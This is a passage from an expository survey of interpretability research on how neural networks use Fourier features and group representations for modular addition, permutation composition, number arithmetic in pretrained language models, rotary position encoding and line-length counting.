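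The network with ordinary attention worked much as Nanda and colleagues had described, and Zhong and colleagues call its method the clock. Attention can supply the products it needs, because attention weights depend on the input and multiply other values computed from it. With constant attention, the network starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

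½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2).

The midpoint lies in the direction w(a + b)/2, which is half the angle needed, and the first factor can be negative and put it on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems. They remove the sign, and |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every t, which doubles the angle. A ReLU layer can compute them because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logits are then approximately

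|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza because it works with points inside the circle and sorts them into slices. Its formula differs from the clock's only in the first factor. Modulo 7 with k = 1, that factor is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, though all four sums equal 1. The pizza is unreliable when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre.

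Zhong and colleagues tested for these differences. The pizza algorithm depends on the two embeddings only through their sum, so the same small change to either embedding should have the same effect on a logit. The similarity of the two effects was 99.4 per cent with constant attention and 33.4 per cent with ordinary attention. A second measure, which runs from 0 if the correct answer's logit depends only on a − b to 1 if a − b makes no difference, was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula explained 75 per cent.

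The same comparison favours the clock for the network of Nanda and colleagues. The clock formula explained 95 per cent of that network's logits. It could explain at most 81 per cent of the logits of an ideal pizza network, because the average of |cos| is 2/π, the average of cos² is 1/2, and (2/π)²/(1/2) is about 0.81.

Zhong and colleagues also blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test of whether the main directions of the embedding were pure waves. Some of those that failed had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.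 A sparse circular spectrum is therefore common in small networks that add, but not universal.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out one more general algorithm. The Chinese remainder theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders after division by several suitable divisors. In a pizza network for addition modulo 59, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4, because its period is 59/15, or about 3.93. A group of such neurons provides something like a remainder after division by 3.93, and several groups together identify the answer. This description fits both kinds of network because it omits how they combine a and b, the step where they differ.

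### When the numbers need a different order

For multiplication modulo a prime, the useful order lists the nonzero numbers as successive powers of a single number. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents modulo 6, so multiplication becomes addition. A complex wave that is perfectly regular in this order has the same magnitude at every nonzero frequency when the numbers are put in their ordinary order. An analyst who used the ordinary order would see a flat spectrum and might conclude that the network had learned no waves.

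This may be why a single measure does not work for all operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that spectral sparsity tracks the learning of modular addition well, while a measure based on the ratio of Fourier coefficients works better for multiplication.

### Networks that combine permutations

The result of applying two permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects) usually depends on which comes first, so permutations cannot all be placed on a circle. Their Fourier transform uses irreducible representations instead of waves. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into smaller representations. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, with one representation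 for each frequency.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks, most of them without attention, to combine the 120 permutations of five objects. They proposed that the network stores a matrix ρ(a) for the first input and ρ(b) for the second, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives answer c the score

trace(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. The score is largest when c = ab. For rotation matrices it equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

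The weights of the researchers' main network consisted almost entirely of two of the six possible nontrivial representations. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden activations corresponding to ρ(ab) in the more important representation, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. That part made up only 11 per cent of the variance of the neurons involved, and most of the rest depended on a alone or b alone. The researchers did not fully work out how ReLU performs the matrix multiplication.

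Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron tests a simple fact about the combined permutation, such as whether it moves the object in place 1 to place 5. Suppose the permutation applied first moves this object to place j, and the second moves the object in place m to place 5. The combination moves the object from 1 to 5 exactly when j = m. The neuron adds one number that depends on j and another that depends on m, and the two cancel when j = m. Enough such facts identify the whole combined permutation.

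The permutations that share a value of j form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup. Stander and colleagues searched all subgroups and found that nearly every neuron's input was almost constant on each coset of one of them. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as expected if a neuron mainly has to distinguish zero from nonzero. They saw no reason to expect this drop under the representation account.

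A function that is constant on cosets has a Fourier transform concentrated on a few representations. Both accounts therefore predict a sparse spectrum, so the spectrum cannot settle the dispute between them. Many of the ablation results also fit both accounts.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that each side had described a real property of the neurons, but neither had a complete mechanism. Each neuron does use a single representation, but it applies the matrices to a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. For the most common representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron combines two of them, and a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair.

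This also explained why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the first representation and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. If an explanation is right, a program based on it should be able to guarantee the network's accuracy without trying every input. For 100 networks, trying every input took 2.2 seconds on average. The program based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent, with close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for most of the others. The program based on cosets could not guarantee any accuracy for any network, though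 Wu and colleagues accept that they may have turned the coset account into a proof too pessimistically. They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction, so those interventions were weak evidence for the coset account.

To explain why training produces representations in the first place, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that every neuron in an idealised network settles on a single irreducible representation. Their proof follows the course of training, whereas the invariance theorem applied to a finished network. It assumes two layers, squaring in place of ReLU, and training on every possible pair of inputs, so it does not cover generalisation to new pairs. For modular addition and other operations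 in which order doesn't matter, the theorem also predicts that all nontrivial frequencies are equally likely. This fits the observation that no frequency modulo a prime is really higher than another.

Networks trained on permutations are more likely to learn some representations than others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how to predict which representations a network learns, and with what probability, from its width and the strength of weight decay. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory from pairs to longer sequences and credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the coset and representation accounts.

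### Adding numbers in a pretrained language model

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so low and high frequencies have different uses. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 per cent of new questions correctly. The model's vocabulary has a single token for each number up to 520, so every answer is one token.

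The researchers converted the output of each attention layer and MLP into scores for all the number tokens, then took the Fourier transform along the number line. Apart from low frequencies, the strongest components had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

For the answer 108, a wave of period 2 raises the scores of all even numbers, and a wave of period 10 can raise those of 98, 108 and 118. Waves with long periods raise the scores of numbers near 108. They don't have to peak exactly there, because the short waves distinguish 108 from its neighbours. In the intermediate scores between layers 20 and 30, the model's best guess was often within 10 of the answer but seldom exactly right, showing the same split between long and short waves.

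Zhou and colleagues tested these roles by filtering the activations. Their high-pass filter removed the waves with periods longer than about 10 from a layer's effect on the number scores, and their low-pass filter removed the shorter ones. Removing low frequencies from the attention layers or high frequencies from the MLPs did not reduce accuracy. They conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly computes its remainders. These frequencies are measured along the number line, so the result does not conflict with the finding that attention tends to smooth a signal along the text.

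The short periods could also arise without trigonometry. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit of a number repeats every ten numbers, so its spectrum contains only the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant. A model that had memorised a table of last digits would have nearly the same short-period spectrum, so the sparse spectrum by itself is weak evidence that the model computes with waves. However, a perfect last-digit detector would also have a strong component of period 3.33, which is not among the main periods that Zhou and colleagues report, so the model probably does something different.

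The waves come from pretraining. A copy of the network trained on addition from random weights showed only low-frequency components and was less accurate. It reached perfect test accuracy when the researchers gave it the pretrained token embeddings. Those embeddings are weights, and their Fourier transforms along the number line have large components at periods 2, 5 and 10 in many models, most likely because people write numbers in base ten.

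*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the internal representation of numbers in three medium-sized language models as a generalised helix. A helix is a curve that circles while rising steadily. If it makes one turn every ten numbers, 7 and 17 have the same angle but different heights, so the representation keeps both the last digit and the size. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices to activations, including the outputs of attention heads and MLPs and the inputs of individual neurons. Their interventions strongly implicated the helix in addition and subtraction, and showed that it also matters for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

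"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models add by the clock method, rotating the helices of a and b into the helix of a + b. Finding a helix is not enough to establish this, because networks that use the pizza method also have circular embeddings. In small networks, researchers distinguished the two methods by testing how the logits depend on a − b, and the same test would be informative for these language models.

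### Frequencies built into the position code

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so transformers need some code for position. Many language models use rotary encoding, whose frequencies come from the designers. Attention compares a list of numbers from the current token, the query, with one from each earlier token, the key. Rotary encoding groups the coordinates of both lists into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If one pair turns by θ per token, its contribution to the attention score is

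r cos(θ(i − j) + φ),

where i and j are the two positions, and r and φ depend on the query and key before rotation. The positions enter only through their difference, by the same subtraction of angles as in the clock.

In the usual design, pair m of a list with d coordinates has θ = 10,000^(−2m/d), with m counted from 0. For d = 128, this gives 64 frequencies. The fastest completes a turn in 6.3 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Every model of this design has these frequencies even before training, so finding them in an attention score is not evidence that the model learned them. Training controls r, and therefore how strongly each frequency affects the score.

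The slow pairs are useful for attending to a token by its meaning. At a distance of 100 tokens, the slowest pair has turned by less than one degree, so its contribution is almost the same as for a neighbouring token. The fastest pair's contribution changes sign within a few tokens, so it is better suited to picking out a token at a particular distance, such as the previous one.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds this use of low frequencies in a trained model. It analyzes activations, measuring how much of the keys' strength lies in each pair. In a head that attends to apostrophes, like the one in Gemma 7B, the strength is concentrated in low-frequency bands. Heads that attend purely by position use the frequencies differently.

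The paper also proves that such bands cannot work reliably over very long texts. The slow pairs still rotate, and at some distance their angles line up so that an irrelevant token gets a high score. For example, at a distance of 27,000 tokens, the slowest pair in the design above has made half a turn, which reverses the sign of its contribution.

### Counting the characters in a line

A language model can also build a position code that its designers did not supply. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, even though its input consists of tokens of varying length rather than characters. The model uses the token lengths to count the characters so far in the line. Its activations represent this count as a point on a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Separate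 features, which the paper compares to place cells in animal brains, each respond to one stretch of the curve.

Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how many characters remain before the edge. In a simplified picture with one circle for the current count and another for the line width, rotating the first by a fixed angle lines it up with the second whenever the two numbers differ by a fixed amount. The model combines several such estimates to determine whether to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by intervening on the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they call visual illusions.

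Curves like this one can look like waves even if the model never computes with waves. If the similarity between the representations of two counts depends only on how far apart the counts are, the main directions of variation are approximately sines and cosines, for the same reason that Fourier waves diagonalise convolution on a ring. Any smooth code for an ordered quantity therefore tends to have strong low frequencies. Smoothness would not explain the periods of 2 and 10 in number representations, because neighbouring numbers are far apart on those circles.
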